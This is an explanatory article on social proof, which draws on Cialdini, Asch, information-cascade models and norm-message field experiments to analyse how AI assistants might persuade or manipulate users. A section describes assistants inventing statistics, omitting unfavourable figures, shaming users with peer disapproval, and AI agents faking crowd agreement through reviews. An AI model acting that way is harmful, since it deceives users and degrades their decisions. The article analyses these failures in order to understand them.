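# How AI assistants use social proof to persuade, and how it can be used to manipulate

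## What social proof is and when it becomes manipulation

Social proof is people's tendency to take what others do or think as a guide to what they should do or think themselves. The term comes from *Influence*, a 1984 book in which the psychologist Robert Cialdini described how salespeople and other professional persuaders get people to agree to things. AI assistants can draw on this tendency whenever they tell a user what other people choose.

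Suppose a woman has just started a job and asks an assistant which of two health insurance plans to take. One has a low monthly premium and a high deductible, the amount she must pay before the insurer pays anything. The other costs more each month and covers more from the start. The assistant replies that most people in her position choose the high-deductible plan.

To judge that reply, she would need to know whether anyone had counted, and whom they counted. "People in her position" could mean new staff at her firm, women of her age, or everyone in the country on a similar salary. If she has a chronic illness and most of them do not, their choice is weak evidence of what would suit her. "Most" could mean 51% or 95%. She would also need to know whether these people chose the plan or just kept their employer's default, whether they were still content with it a year later, and whether anyone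 earns a commission if she picks it too. The reply includes none of this information, though it may still be good advice.

### Two kinds of influence and two kinds of norm

A remark about other people can influence someone for different reasons. The usual names for these reasons come from Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational influence means accepting what one learns from others as evidence about reality, because they may know something one does not. Normative influence means conforming to others' expectations to gain acceptance or avoid disapproval. The BCcampus textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* gives the examples of a traveller who follows other passengers towards the baggage carousel, which is informational influence, and someone who tries to fit in by buying shoes she cannot afford, which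 is normative. Informational influence usually changes what a person privately believes, while a person under normative influence may go along with a group without believing any of it.

The two commonly occur together, as Deutsch and Gerard noted, and their experiment illustrates how hard it is to separate them. They ran 101 students through the line-matching task from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which accomplices of the experimenter give plainly wrong answers. Some students sat facing three accomplices and spoke their answers aloud. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and saw what three fellow students had supposedly answered from bulbs on a panel. A hidden accomplice actually controlled the bulbs from a master switchboard.

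Over 36 judgements, students in the face-to-face condition made an average of 7.1 errors in the direction of the false majority. Behind partitions, where they saw the others' answers only as lights on a panel, they still made 5.9. That figure rose to 12.5 when the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, so that each student's mistakes would hurt the others' chances of winning. Seven of the fifteen students in that condition mentioned feeling obliged to their group, and nobody did in the condition without a prize, so the increase looks normative. The remaining 5.9 errors are not a clean measure of informational influence, because many students had not grasped that the others could not identify them. Students who first wrote their own answer on a sheet of paper made far fewer such errors, between 1.4 and 2.5.

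Remarks about other people can describe two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, and an injunctive norm is what most of them approve of. On a commuter train, for example, most passengers look at their phones (a descriptive norm) and disapprove of anyone playing music aloud (an injunctive norm). Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, argued that earlier research had confused the two, partly because people often do what they approve of. In their view, people follow a descriptive norm because it suggests what is likely to work, and an injunctive norm because others may reward or punish them socially.

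An experiment on littering separated what people approve of from what they actually do. Visitors returning to their cars in a hospital garage found a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. The researchers had either swept the garage clean or strewn it with rubbish. In the clean garage, 11% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 41% in the littered one. When an accomplice had just dropped a handbill in front of them, which drew their eyes to the floor, the figures were 6% and 54%. Public disapproval of littering was presumably the same throughout, but the evidence of what other people did there varied, as did the attention drivers paid to it.

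Cialdini and colleagues also predicted that a single piece of litter in a clean place would reduce littering by drawing attention to how clean the place was. At an amusement park, the littering rate fell from 18% with no litter to 10% with one handbill on the path, but the drop was not statistically significant. The open textbook chapter *Social Norms*, from FORRT, summarises a 2021 replication, which again found that a clean or dirty setting affects littering, but also that even one piece of litter could lead people to break the norm. The effect of a clean or dirty setting therefore has better support than the predicted benefit of a single piece of litter.

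An assistant can report a descriptive norm, such as "Most people like you choose this plan," or an injunctive one, such as "Your colleagues would think the other plan extravagant." A listener who is told only what others do can easily infer what they would approve of.

Online, people mostly see others' choices through social cues, which are displayed signs of those choices, such as a star rating, a count of likes, or a friend's name under a post. A platform can show a friend's name only if it has a social graph, which is a record of who is connected to whom and often how closely. An assistant can summarise social cues for a user and, with access to the graph, can pick out particular friends. AI agents, which take actions over many steps such as running an account or buying a product, can also create social cues, for example by giving five stars to a kettle they bought.

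### Persuasion by reasons, and manipulation

Trying to change someone's mind is not wrong in itself. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion tries to shape what people believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation tries to do this by misrepresenting information or exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts), in ways likely to degrade people's decision-making. Deception is a form of manipulation that instils a false belief. Coercion falls outside persuasion because it leaves a person no real option to refuse.

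On this view, manipulation is harmful because of how it influences people, regardless of the outcome. If the assistant tricks the woman into the plan that happens to suit her, it has still interfered with her choice. Honest reasons can also lead to a bad outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good arguments to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing about the child's allergy. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is typically bad, but he uses the word broadly enough to include the small tactics people use to ease awkward conversations.

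*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) builds on the same definitions and adds a test: rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. Such tests are hard to apply because a persuader may combine good evidence with manipulation. A fitness coach, for example, may cite sound research on exercise while shaming a client about his body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats distinguishing harmful manipulation from legitimate influence as an unsolved problem.

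An influential view in philosophy is that all manipulation is hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. This fits a rigged rating or a secretly filtered set of reviews very well, but it fits peer pressure badly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) points out, people commonly call peer pressure manipulative even though its target can hardly fail to notice it. Some defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that the manipulator's intention stays hidden, but teenagers who press a friend to smoke are open about what they want.

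A rival account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. Peer pressure is hard to fit into this account too, because it need not involve any factual mistake. Other philosophers count pressure that stops short of coercion as manipulation, which would include peer pressure, though most of them claim only that some manipulation works this way. In Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, which combines the two ideas, manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't explain why two such different things are both called manipulation. The combined definition is nevertheless the most useful one for social proof, which can go wrong in both ways. Following this pattern, manipulation is influence that works by deceiving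 people, bypassing their reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it, rather than by giving them reasons.

Published lists of manipulative techniques cannot replace that judgement. El-Sayed and colleagues include "social conformity pressure" among manipulative strategies, with examples ranging from warnings of disapproval to statements about what most other people do. Taken literally, that would make the remark about the insurance plan manipulative even when it is accurate and helpful, which their own definition of rational persuasion does not support. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which deals with AI systems influencing one another, excludes accurate citation of evidence from persuasion, labels any request presented as common or normal practice as social proof, and puts "everyone else is doing this" under peer pressure. A remark that most people do something could fit any of these three descriptions,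 depending on the basis for the remark and how the speaker uses it.

### The same remark in four cases

**A true and relevant statistic.** Suppose the employer's records show that 72% of staff of the woman's age, with medical costs as low as hers, actively chose the high-deductible plan. The assistant gives her the figure, the group and the source. She now has a reason that would hold up if she checked it, and she can still decide against it. Following the majority is a shortcut, but Cialdini and colleagues observe that people who copy what most others do can usually choose efficiently and well. Offering her a shortcut where it works, with the means to check whether it works, does not make her decision worse.

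**A true but selected statistic.** Now suppose the records also show that a third of those people left the plan after a year, and the assistant leaves this out so that she will not be put off. Everything it says is still true. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) uses the term "rational manipulation" for cases where a persuader sincerely believes what they are arguing for but deliberately omits a true fact that the listener might count against it. The persuader fears the fact will mislead the listener, who has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey thinks this usually wrongs the listener, who would not have agreed to it, and notes that the method stops working once the listener knows about it.

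Every answer leaves something out, so the exceptions matter. Breakey does not count it as manipulation to lead with the strongest evidence when time is short, or to argue one side in a role where everyone expects that, such as a salesperson's. The first exception seldom applies to an assistant, because the user can keep asking questions. Whether the second applies is harder to judge. A user who believes she is consulting an adviser does not expect a sales pitch, and if the insurer pays for the recommendation, the omission works because she does not expect one. Breakey's definition assumes that someone behind the advice believes it, so it does not cover the worse case of an assistant that pushes the plan only for the commission.

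**An invented statistic** is deception, and it is the easiest case to classify. Nobody has counted anything, and the assistant produces the 72% because it sounds convincing. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, identifies this when the model's written reasoning shows no solid evidence or source but its reply offers specific false data to support its position. This rule can only be applied when the model's reasoning is available to read.

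Whether fabrication requires intent is less settled. The question matters in practice for language models, which can produce a plausible figure without any plan to mislead. Akbulut and colleagues speak of *deliberately* circumventing a person's capacity to reason. The definition in El-Sayed and colleagues depends on how likely the output is to convince and whether it misrepresents. Michael Klenk goes further and makes carelessness central to manipulation, which he describes as influencing others without regard for whether the method reveals reasons to them. The last two accounts suit machine-written advice better, because they can be applied without settling what a model intends. With or without intent, the woman is mistaken in believing that someone counted.

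**A true statistic can be used to shame someone.** Suppose the 72% is accurate again, but the assistant adds that her colleagues will think her wasteful if she takes the more expensive plan, and repeats this each time she hesitates. The assistant is now using the statistic to threaten her standing rather than inform her about the plans, so the influence has changed from informational to normative. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists the extreme form as "social punishment", forcing someone to conform through group pressure. The joint definition covers this case, but the hidden-influence view has trouble accounting for it, because the pressure requires no false belief and the assistant hides nothing.

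Sometimes a person also needs to know what others would disapprove of. Someone who asks what to wear to a funeral wants to know what would offend the family. Mentioning disapproval becomes manipulative when other people's approval isn't relevant to the question, or when the assistant keeps pressing the point out of proportion to its importance. Colleagues' approval, for example, is hardly relevant to a choice of insurance they will probably never see.

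### Four ways an assistant can go wrong

The remark about the insurance plan came from one assistant and relied on one body of records. When ratings, reviews and other AI systems are also involved, an assistant's use of social proof can fail in four main ways.

An AI assistant can make up evidence of what other people think or do, such as a figure, a testimonial or a consensus. It can also use real evidence selectively, by reporting the people who chose one option and leaving out those who chose another, or by singling out people's disapproval to shame someone. Several AI agents can also post reviews or fill a discussion themselves, so that their agreement looks like many separate opinions when it may come from a single model or operator. Students in a 1955 experiment faced something similar when they sat behind partitions and saw three bulbs that seemed to show other participants' answers,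 but were all controlled by one person.

Finally, an assistant can pass on social proof that someone else faked. Astroturfing, an organised campaign that poses as the spontaneous opinion of many people, predates AI assistants and was aimed at human readers. An assistant can summarise a page of bought reviews accurately and completely, and even name its source, and still leave the user with a false belief about what other customers think. The seller who bought the reviews has then misled her without contacting her directly.

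## How one person's choice becomes evidence for the next

Bought reviews mislead people because genuine reviews are usually worth heeding. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city who picks the busier of two restaurants. Following the crowd is rational if the diners inside know more about the food than she does. How far she should trust them depends on how often such people are right and whether they chose independently.

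### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose that one of two restaurants, A and B, is better for everyone, but a visitor has no idea which, so for her the odds that A is better are 1 to 1. Anyone who forms their own opinion picks the better restaurant with probability p. A recommendation of A from such a person is p/(1−p) times as likely if A is better as if B is better, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that A is better by p/(1−p). When p is 0.7, that factor is about 2.33.

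One recommendation raises her confidence in A from 50% to 70%, and a second raises it to 84%. Each recommendation multiplies the odds by 2.33, so a third brings them to about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. When three people who are each wrong 30% of the time agree, they are therefore a slightly better guide than a single expert who is wrong 10% of the time.

Three recommendations for restaurant A count as three pieces of evidence only if the three people formed their opinions independently. If two of them were repeating what the third had told them, they would have said the same thing whichever restaurant was better, so their recommendations shouldn't change the visitor's odds. The visitor should still be only 70% confident that A is better, the same as after hearing one recommendation.

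She also needs to hear from the people who disagree. If ten people formed their opinions separately, three favouring A and seven favouring B, and an assistant passed on only the three, she would be 93% confident that A is better, when the chance based on all ten opinions is about 3%. If some recommendations may be fake, each one should shift her odds by less than the full factor of 2.33.

### How many voices a crowd contains

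Most real opinions are only partly independent of one another. Two people reviewing a restaurant may have read the same guidebook or eaten there on the same bad night. The effective number of independent voices measures this overlap.

Say that n people each give a restaurant a score, that their scores typically miss its true quality by similar amounts, and that the average correlation between their errors is r. Independent errors tend to cancel out, so averaging n independent scores divides the variance (the average squared error) by n. Correlated errors cancel less well, and the variance of the average is 1 + (n−1)r times as large as it would otherwise be. The n scores are therefore only as accurate as this number of independent ones:

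n / (1 + (n−1)r)

Ten voices with a correlation of r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent voices. Adding more people hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r. A thousand voices count as fewer than two at r = 0.5 and about ten at r = 0.1.

The correlation that matters is between people's errors, since two careful judges may agree because both are right. The formula is exact for averaged scores but only a rough guide for yes-or-no recommendations. In practice, the harder problem is that someone looking at a thousand ratings can see how many there are (n) but has little idea how correlated their errors are (r). The raters may have seen the same advertisement or earlier review or, if they are AI agents, may share the same underlying model.

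### How a cascade starts

People who can see each other's choices create this kind of correlation themselves. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons perfectly and nobody cares about fitting in. In the paper's model, people choose one after another. Each has some private information and can see what everyone before them chose, but not what those people knew.

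In the restaurant example, each diner arrives with a private hint, such as a friend's tip, that points to the better restaurant with probability 0.7. The first diner has no other information and follows the hint.

The second diner can infer the first diner's hint from where the first is sitting. If the second diner's own hint agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel, the odds return to 1 to 1, and the second diner tosses a coin.

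Suppose the first two diners have both gone to A, and the third diner's hint favours B. The first diner's choice multiplies the odds on A by 7/3 and the third diner's hint multiplies them by 3/7, so these cancel, leaving only the second diner's choice. The second diner saw the first in A, and would always join them with a hint for A, but only half the time with a hint for B. The chance that the second diner chooses A is therefore 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 if A is better, and 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65 if B is better. This choice is still some evidence for A. It puts the odds at 0.85 to 0.65, or a 57% chance that A is better, so the third diner should go to A despite the hint for B.

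The third diner goes to A whichever restaurant their hint favors, so the fourth learns nothing from that choice. The fourth and every later diner are therefore in the same position the third was in. This is an information cascade. A queue of a thousand people outside A provides no more evidence than the first two diners' choices, which justify about 75% confidence in A, less than the 84% that two independent recommendations would give.

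If the first two diners choose different restaurants, their choices cancel and the third starts afresh. This restart makes it easy to work out how often the crowd ends up in the wrong place. Suppose A is better. The first diner gets a wrong hint with probability 1−p and goes to B. The second then joins them there with probability (1−p) + p/2, by having a wrong hint too or by having a right one and losing the coin toss. Multiplied together, these give (1−p)(2−p)/2, which is 0.195 at p = 0.7. The first two split with probability p(1−p), or 0.21, and the process begins again. If W is the total chance of a wrong cascade, then W = 0.195 + 0.21W, so W is 0.195/0.79, or about 25%. In general:

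W = (1−p)(2−p) / (2(1−p+p²))

A diner who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, and watching an endless line of predecessors lowers that only to 25%. If just eleven diners had compared their hints and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only 8% of the time. More accurate hints help, but even when hints are right 90% of the time, 6% of cascades are wrong. Cascades also start quickly. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when hints are almost worthless, the chance that a cascade has begun after ten people is more than 99.9%.

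### Eight versions of the same music market

It is hard to tell whether a hit song would still have been a hit if different people had heard it first, because we normally see only one course of events. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports two experiments that addressed this problem by running the same market several times in parallel. Visitors to the study's website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The two experiments had 14,341 participants in total, most of them recruited through a website popular with American teenagers and young adults.

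A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. These participants also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero. The researchers used downloads in the group without counts to measure a song's quality, meaning only how much this audience liked it when they couldn't see others' choices.

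In both experiments, success was more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the group without counts, with popular songs taking a bigger share of downloads and unpopular ones a smaller share. Success was also less predictable, as a song's share varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

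Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, in which the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of placing them randomly in a grid. This comparison is less controlled than the one between worlds. A song at the top of a list is easier to find, whatever people infer from its popularity, and 74% of participants in the second experiment were female, compared with 36% in the first.

In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data and found that the counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Judging the songs for themselves gave people some protection when the crowd was wrong, but people don't have that protection when they can't sample something before they commit, as with a health insurance plan.

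### What one random vote does

In a randomised experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the same feedback on a working news-aggregation site. Over five months, they gave some of 101,281 comments an initial up-vote, gave others a down-vote and left the rest alone. Because they assigned the votes at random, any later difference in ratings had to come from the initial vote and not from the quality of the comment.

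When researchers planted an up-vote on a comment, the next person to see it was 32% more likely to up-vote it than a comment left untouched, and its final rating was 25% higher on average, MIT News reported. Planted down-votes attracted further down-votes, but they also prompted other readers to up-vote the comment, and the two responses cancelled out in the long-run ratings. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports that the team found little sign that the planted votes had merely drawn in a different kind of voter. At least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

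Herding also varied by topic, appearing under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music market, asked whether the bias towards praise was a general feature of social feedback or specific to that site.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cast random votes on 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 comments. An up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and a down-vote lowered it by 5%. For comments, up-votes had no significant effect on the average score, but a single down-vote cut the final score by 37%, which suggests that later voters added to the criticism instead of correcting it.

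This may be because the two sites order comments differently. Reddit uses votes to decide what people see, so a down-vote can push a comment out of the default view before anyone can defend it. The site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by recency, so a vote did not change where a comment appeared. Its 25% increase is therefore better evidence that seeing a vote changes people's judgement. The Reddit figures also include the effect of visibility, which Glenski and Weninger think accounts for most of the gain from up-votes on posts.

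### Where the model breaks

In the cascade model, people see what others chose but not why. A reviewer who writes that the fish was excellent and the service slow shares some of the private information that the choice of restaurant alone wouldn't reveal. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this model with one in which everyone can see earlier people's information as well as their actions. In that second model, each new hint becomes public even if the person who has it follows the crowd, so a long enough run of contrary hints will eventually change what people choose. A page of detailed reviews is closer to the second model than a sales count is. An assistant that condenses those reviews into "most people recommend it" removes the reviewers' reasons and leaves something like a sales count.

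People also trust their own information more than the model predicts. In a 2007 laboratory experiment by Goeree and colleagues, participants each drew a ball from one of two urns and were paid to guess which urn it was. They could see everyone's earlier guesses, but only their own ball. Van de Rijt reanalysed the results in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019). When about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of participants also guessed wrong, compared with 57% when 64% of earlier guesses were wrong. Sticking with one's own ball against a large majority is usually a mistake, but it helps later participants by revealing information that a perfectly rational follower would have kept hidden.

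A worse option can keep an early lead only if that lead makes each new person at least as likely to choose it as earlier people were. Suppose 15% of people would prefer an option if left alone, but 95% of early choosers happened to pick it. If newcomers give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them will choose it. The smaller lead then has less influence on the next group, so it keeps shrinking.

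In the music market, van de Rijt found that popularity tended to match quality more closely over time. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half, and the match improved in all eight worlds of the first experiment and in seven of the eight in the second. In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts had reversed the rankings partway through, giving the most popular song the download count of the least popular. By the second half of the participants after the switch, the best song was again ahead of the worst in both worlds, by 75 downloads to 74 in one and by 99 to 58 in the other. Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment of his own, with seven choices between pairs of things such as wallpapers, songs and election candidates. He gave the less-liked option a head start each time, and the better-liked one eventually won all seven.

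These results are good evidence against the idea that early accidents usually last for ever, but they depend on conditions that many websites do not meet. Unpopular options must stay easy to find, for example, but a site that ranks by popularity tends to bury them. Correction also takes time, so it doesn't help people who chose while the wrong option was ahead, or a product that never gets more than a dozen reviews.

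Cascades in the model are fragile. Everyone in the long queue outside A knows that it may have started with two lucky guesses, so a little public evidence can outweigh it. If each diner's hint is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), a newspaper review in favour of B that is right only 60% of the time is enough to make the next diner follow their own hint again. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest a possible case from a village in New Mexico, where a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers planting it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse.

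Even rare public information helps a crowd choose correctly. When each person's private information is right 75% of the time, the crowd settles on the correct option in 81% of cases. This rises to 86% if an average of one extra, equally accurate piece of information becomes public for every thousand people, and to 98% with ten per thousand. Conformity based on normative influence is harder to disrupt, because each person who conforms adds to the pressure on the rest.

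### Why early fakes can matter more than late ones

Suppose B is the better restaurant, and the owner of A pays someone to sit in the window before any real customer arrives. The first real diner mistakes this person for a customer and joins them with probability 0.65, either because their hint is wrong or because it is right but they lose the coin toss. If they join, a wrong cascade starts. If they go to B instead, the two choices cancel out and the risk of a wrong cascade returns to the usual 25%. One fake customer therefore raises the chance of a wrong cascade from 25% to 74%, and two make it certain.

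In the model, adding fake customers to A has no effect once a cascade towards B has started. That result is too strong for real life, because it depends on later diners ignoring any choice that doesn't fit the pattern. But early fakes have a similar advantage when ratings are simply averaged. If a kettle has one genuine review of three stars, a single fake five-star review raises its average to four. If it has a thousand genuine reviews averaging three stars, the seller needs a thousand fake five-star reviews to raise the average to four.

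In the model, if the first person to choose is known to have the most accurate information, everyone else follows, and the crowd's choice reflects one person's opinion. Someone who can pass for that expert can therefore steer the whole group by faking a single choice.

Field experiments support a weaker version of this. In a 2014 study, van de Rijt and his colleagues picked Kickstarter crowdfunding projects that had no funding yet and gave each zero, one or four donations. Projects given four donations attracted about eight times as many further donations as those given none. They attracted only 1.9 times as many as those given one, and that difference was not statistically significant. Most of the gain apparently came from the first donation. However, the planted donations made no detectable difference to how many projects reached their funding goal.

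Glenski and Weninger voted on Reddit posts and comments after delays of up to an hour. An up-vote on a comment had less effect the longer they waited, and no detectable effect after an hour. Votes on posts had about the same effect whether they came immediately or an hour later.

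## How strongly social signals move choices

Diners in the cascade model know little about the two restaurants except where other people went, so one fake customer can redirect a whole queue. Real choices usually also depend on prices, habits and what people can see for themselves. The influence of social proof relative to these factors varies widely between experiments. In some lab studies, people give the group's wrong answer about a third of the time, while in some hotels a sign about other guests makes no measurable difference.

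### Lines and political opinions

In Solomon Asch's line-matching experiments of the 1950s, students said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On some rounds, Asch's accomplices in the group all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students answered wrongly 36.8% of the time on those rounds, according to *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023). People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake.

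That 36.8% is a share of answers, though people often read it as a share of students. In a 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, 35% of answers on critical trials were wrong, but *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* reports that 59% of participants conformed at least once.

The accomplices' influence depended on their being unanimous. Asch reported in 1955 that when one accomplice gave the right answer, students made only about a quarter as many errors, even though the student and that accomplice were still heavily outnumbered. If the same holds for written advice, an assistant that mentions only what most people chose may be leaving out the information that would help a user resist the majority.

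*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments that used Asch's task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, people gave the group's wrong answer on 29% of critical trials, and on 25% in the experiments that followed Asch's procedure most closely. Rates in individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. The average effect size, d, was 0.92. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Conformity declined in the American experiments after the 1950s, and across countries it was higher where people put more weight on their group's goals.

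Students in Asch's experiment may have given in to the group because nothing depended on their answers. Franzen and Mader tested this at the University of Bern in 2021, with five accomplices per group and 202 participants in the analysis. Half of the participants received one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of a 20-franc fee. Participants without this bonus were wrong on 33% of critical trials, compared with 25% for those who received it, so the bonus reduced errors by about a quarter. The experiment did not test larger bonuses.

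The same people then answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics in front of the group. When the accomplices said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the accomplices said the opposite. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions. Franzen and Mader call this "astonishingly close" to the result for lines, but the two numbers measure different things. The 33% is a rise from almost no errors, while the 38 points are the difference between people who heard the group say yes and people who heard it say no. Nobody answered the political questions without hearing the group. If the pressure towards yes and the pressure towards no were equally strong, each moved the answers by about 19 points.

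An experiment that Richard Crutchfield published in 1955 did include people who answered alone. Only 19% of them agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who believed the rest of their group agreed. The effect is large, but the groups had only 40 and 50 people. In Bern, participants spoke aloud in front of others, so some may have kept their own opinion to themselves.

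### Towels in hotel bathrooms

Reading an assistant's advice is more like reading a printed sign about what strangers did than facing five people waiting for an answer. *A Room with a Viewpoint* (Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius, 2008) tested such signs in a mid-priced hotel in the American Southwest, where guests didn't know they were in a study. Each of 190 bathrooms received one of two signs at random. One asked guests to help save the environment by reusing their towels, and the other added that almost 75% of guests asked to do this did so. Room attendants recorded whether each guest reused at least one towel on the first possible day.

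Among guests who saw the environmental sign, 35.1% reused a towel, compared with 44.1% of those who read the one about other guests. This difference of 9 percentage points comes from 433 stays. If the signs worked equally well, a difference that large would still occur by chance about one time in twenty.

A second experiment in the same hotel, with 1,595 observations, compared the environmental sign with four that mentioned other people. Guests reused their towels 37.2% of the time with the environmental sign and 44.5% on average with the other four. The most effective sign, at 49.3%, said that 75% of guests who had stayed in that particular room had reused their towels. This is surprising because a room's previous guests know no more about towel reuse than guests in other rooms, and a separate group of people rated being a guest in a particular room as less important to their identity than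 being a hotel guest, a citizen, or a man or woman. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience to follow local habits, and then do so even where the location is irrelevant.

The room-specific sign also shows how easily a precise figure can mislead. Every room's sign gave the same 75%, attributed to a 2003 study that Goldstein and colleagues call "ostensible". *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited* (Bohner and Schlüter, 2014) describes a test in which another American team gave guests real figures for their own rooms, ranging from 33% to 92%, along with a statement that many guests approved of saving energy. This message did not raise reuse above the level in a control group, while a similar message giving 75% for the whole hotel did. The room-specific message lost its advantage, although the varying percentages make the comparison untidy.

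Bohner and Schlüter tested towel-reuse messages in a four-star hotel in north-west Germany, with 724 observations in 162 rooms. They rotated five messages weekly among the hotel's five floors, so that every floor had each message once. Towel reuse was 81.9% with messages about other guests and 83.7% with the plain environmental message. The message about guests who had stayed in the same room did worse than the one about hotel guests in general, at 78.0% against 85.6%. One possible reason is that German guests were already reusing towels more often than the rate on the sign, so it gave them little reason to reuse more.

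Carlsson et al. (2017) pooled seven towel studies, most of which had found no significant effect. An earlier analysis had concluded that the combined data were about 37 times as likely if such messages work as if they don't. That analysis treated all the guests as if they had stayed in one hotel, which can distort the result when reuse rates already differ between hotels. When Carlsson et al. kept the studies separate, the figure fell to between 7 and 12. When they also allowed the effect to vary between hotels, it fell further and the evidence became inconclusive. They found no sign of publication bias. Their pooled estimate implies that the messages would raise a reuse rate of 37% to about 42%, an increase roughly half the size of the gap in the first experiment.

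In a much larger online test, reported in *Hotels re-explored*, Ekelund and Bergquist (2023) asked 2,004 Americans how likely they would be to reuse their towels after reading one of five appeals. The room-specific message made no significant difference. It also made no significant difference in a second experiment, with 2,540 people, about choosing a vegetarian hotel breakfast. Participants in the towel experiment already intended to reuse their towels, which left little room for an increase, and imagining a hotel stay is a weak test of how people behave during a real one.

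### Neighbours' electricity bills

*The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment with 290 households in San Marcos, California. The researchers read the households' electricity meters themselves to measure use over weeks, and left messages on each door. Each message gave the household's recent electricity use, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving energy. On half of the messages, chosen at random, a researcher also drew a happy face for households below the average or a sad face for those above it.

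Among households shown the neighborhood average without a smiling or frowning face, those that had used more than average cut their use from 21.47 to 20.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day in the following week. Those that had used less than average increased theirs from 10.38 to 11.27. Heavy users can learn from an average that they stand out, but frugal people can also learn that they could use more without being unusual. Schultz and colleagues warn that a campus campaign announcing that most students have "four or fewer" drinks at parties could similarly encourage students who don't drink to drink.

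The happy face seemed to prevent this. Average use among low users who received one went from 10.34 to 10.58 kWh, a change too small to distinguish from chance. These households had already learned that they used less energy than average (a descriptive norm), and the face added that using little was good (an injunctive norm). High users who received a sad face cut their use by 1.72 kWh, compared with 1.22 kWh for those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

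The reversal is less certain than its fame suggests, because every household received a message. A family that was away during the first readings would use little electricity then and more later, with or without a note on the door. The fairest comparison is between low users whose notes had a face and those whose notes didn't, since both groups had the same chance of this rebound. In the first week, use rose by 0.65 kWh more in the group without a face. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of about 0.9 kWh, so chance could explain the gap. Over the next three weeks the gap was 0.88 kWh, just outside its margin of error. The face therefore probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much low users would have changed without a message.

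The company Opower turned this idea into letters that utilities send to their customers. According to *Opower*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, each letter compares a household with 100 neighbours whose homes are similar in size and have the same type of heating. Utilities chose at random which households received the letters, so the programme produced some of the largest experiments in this field. Allcott (2011), in *Social norms and energy conservation*, analysed trials with 600,000 households and found that the average programme cut electricity use by 2.0%. A short-run price rise of 11% to 20% would have had a similar effect.

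An average American home uses 10,766 kWh a year, so 2% is about 0.6 kWh a day, enough to run a 60-watt bulb for ten hours. Social comparison doesn't account for all of this saving, because the reports also include advice on saving energy.

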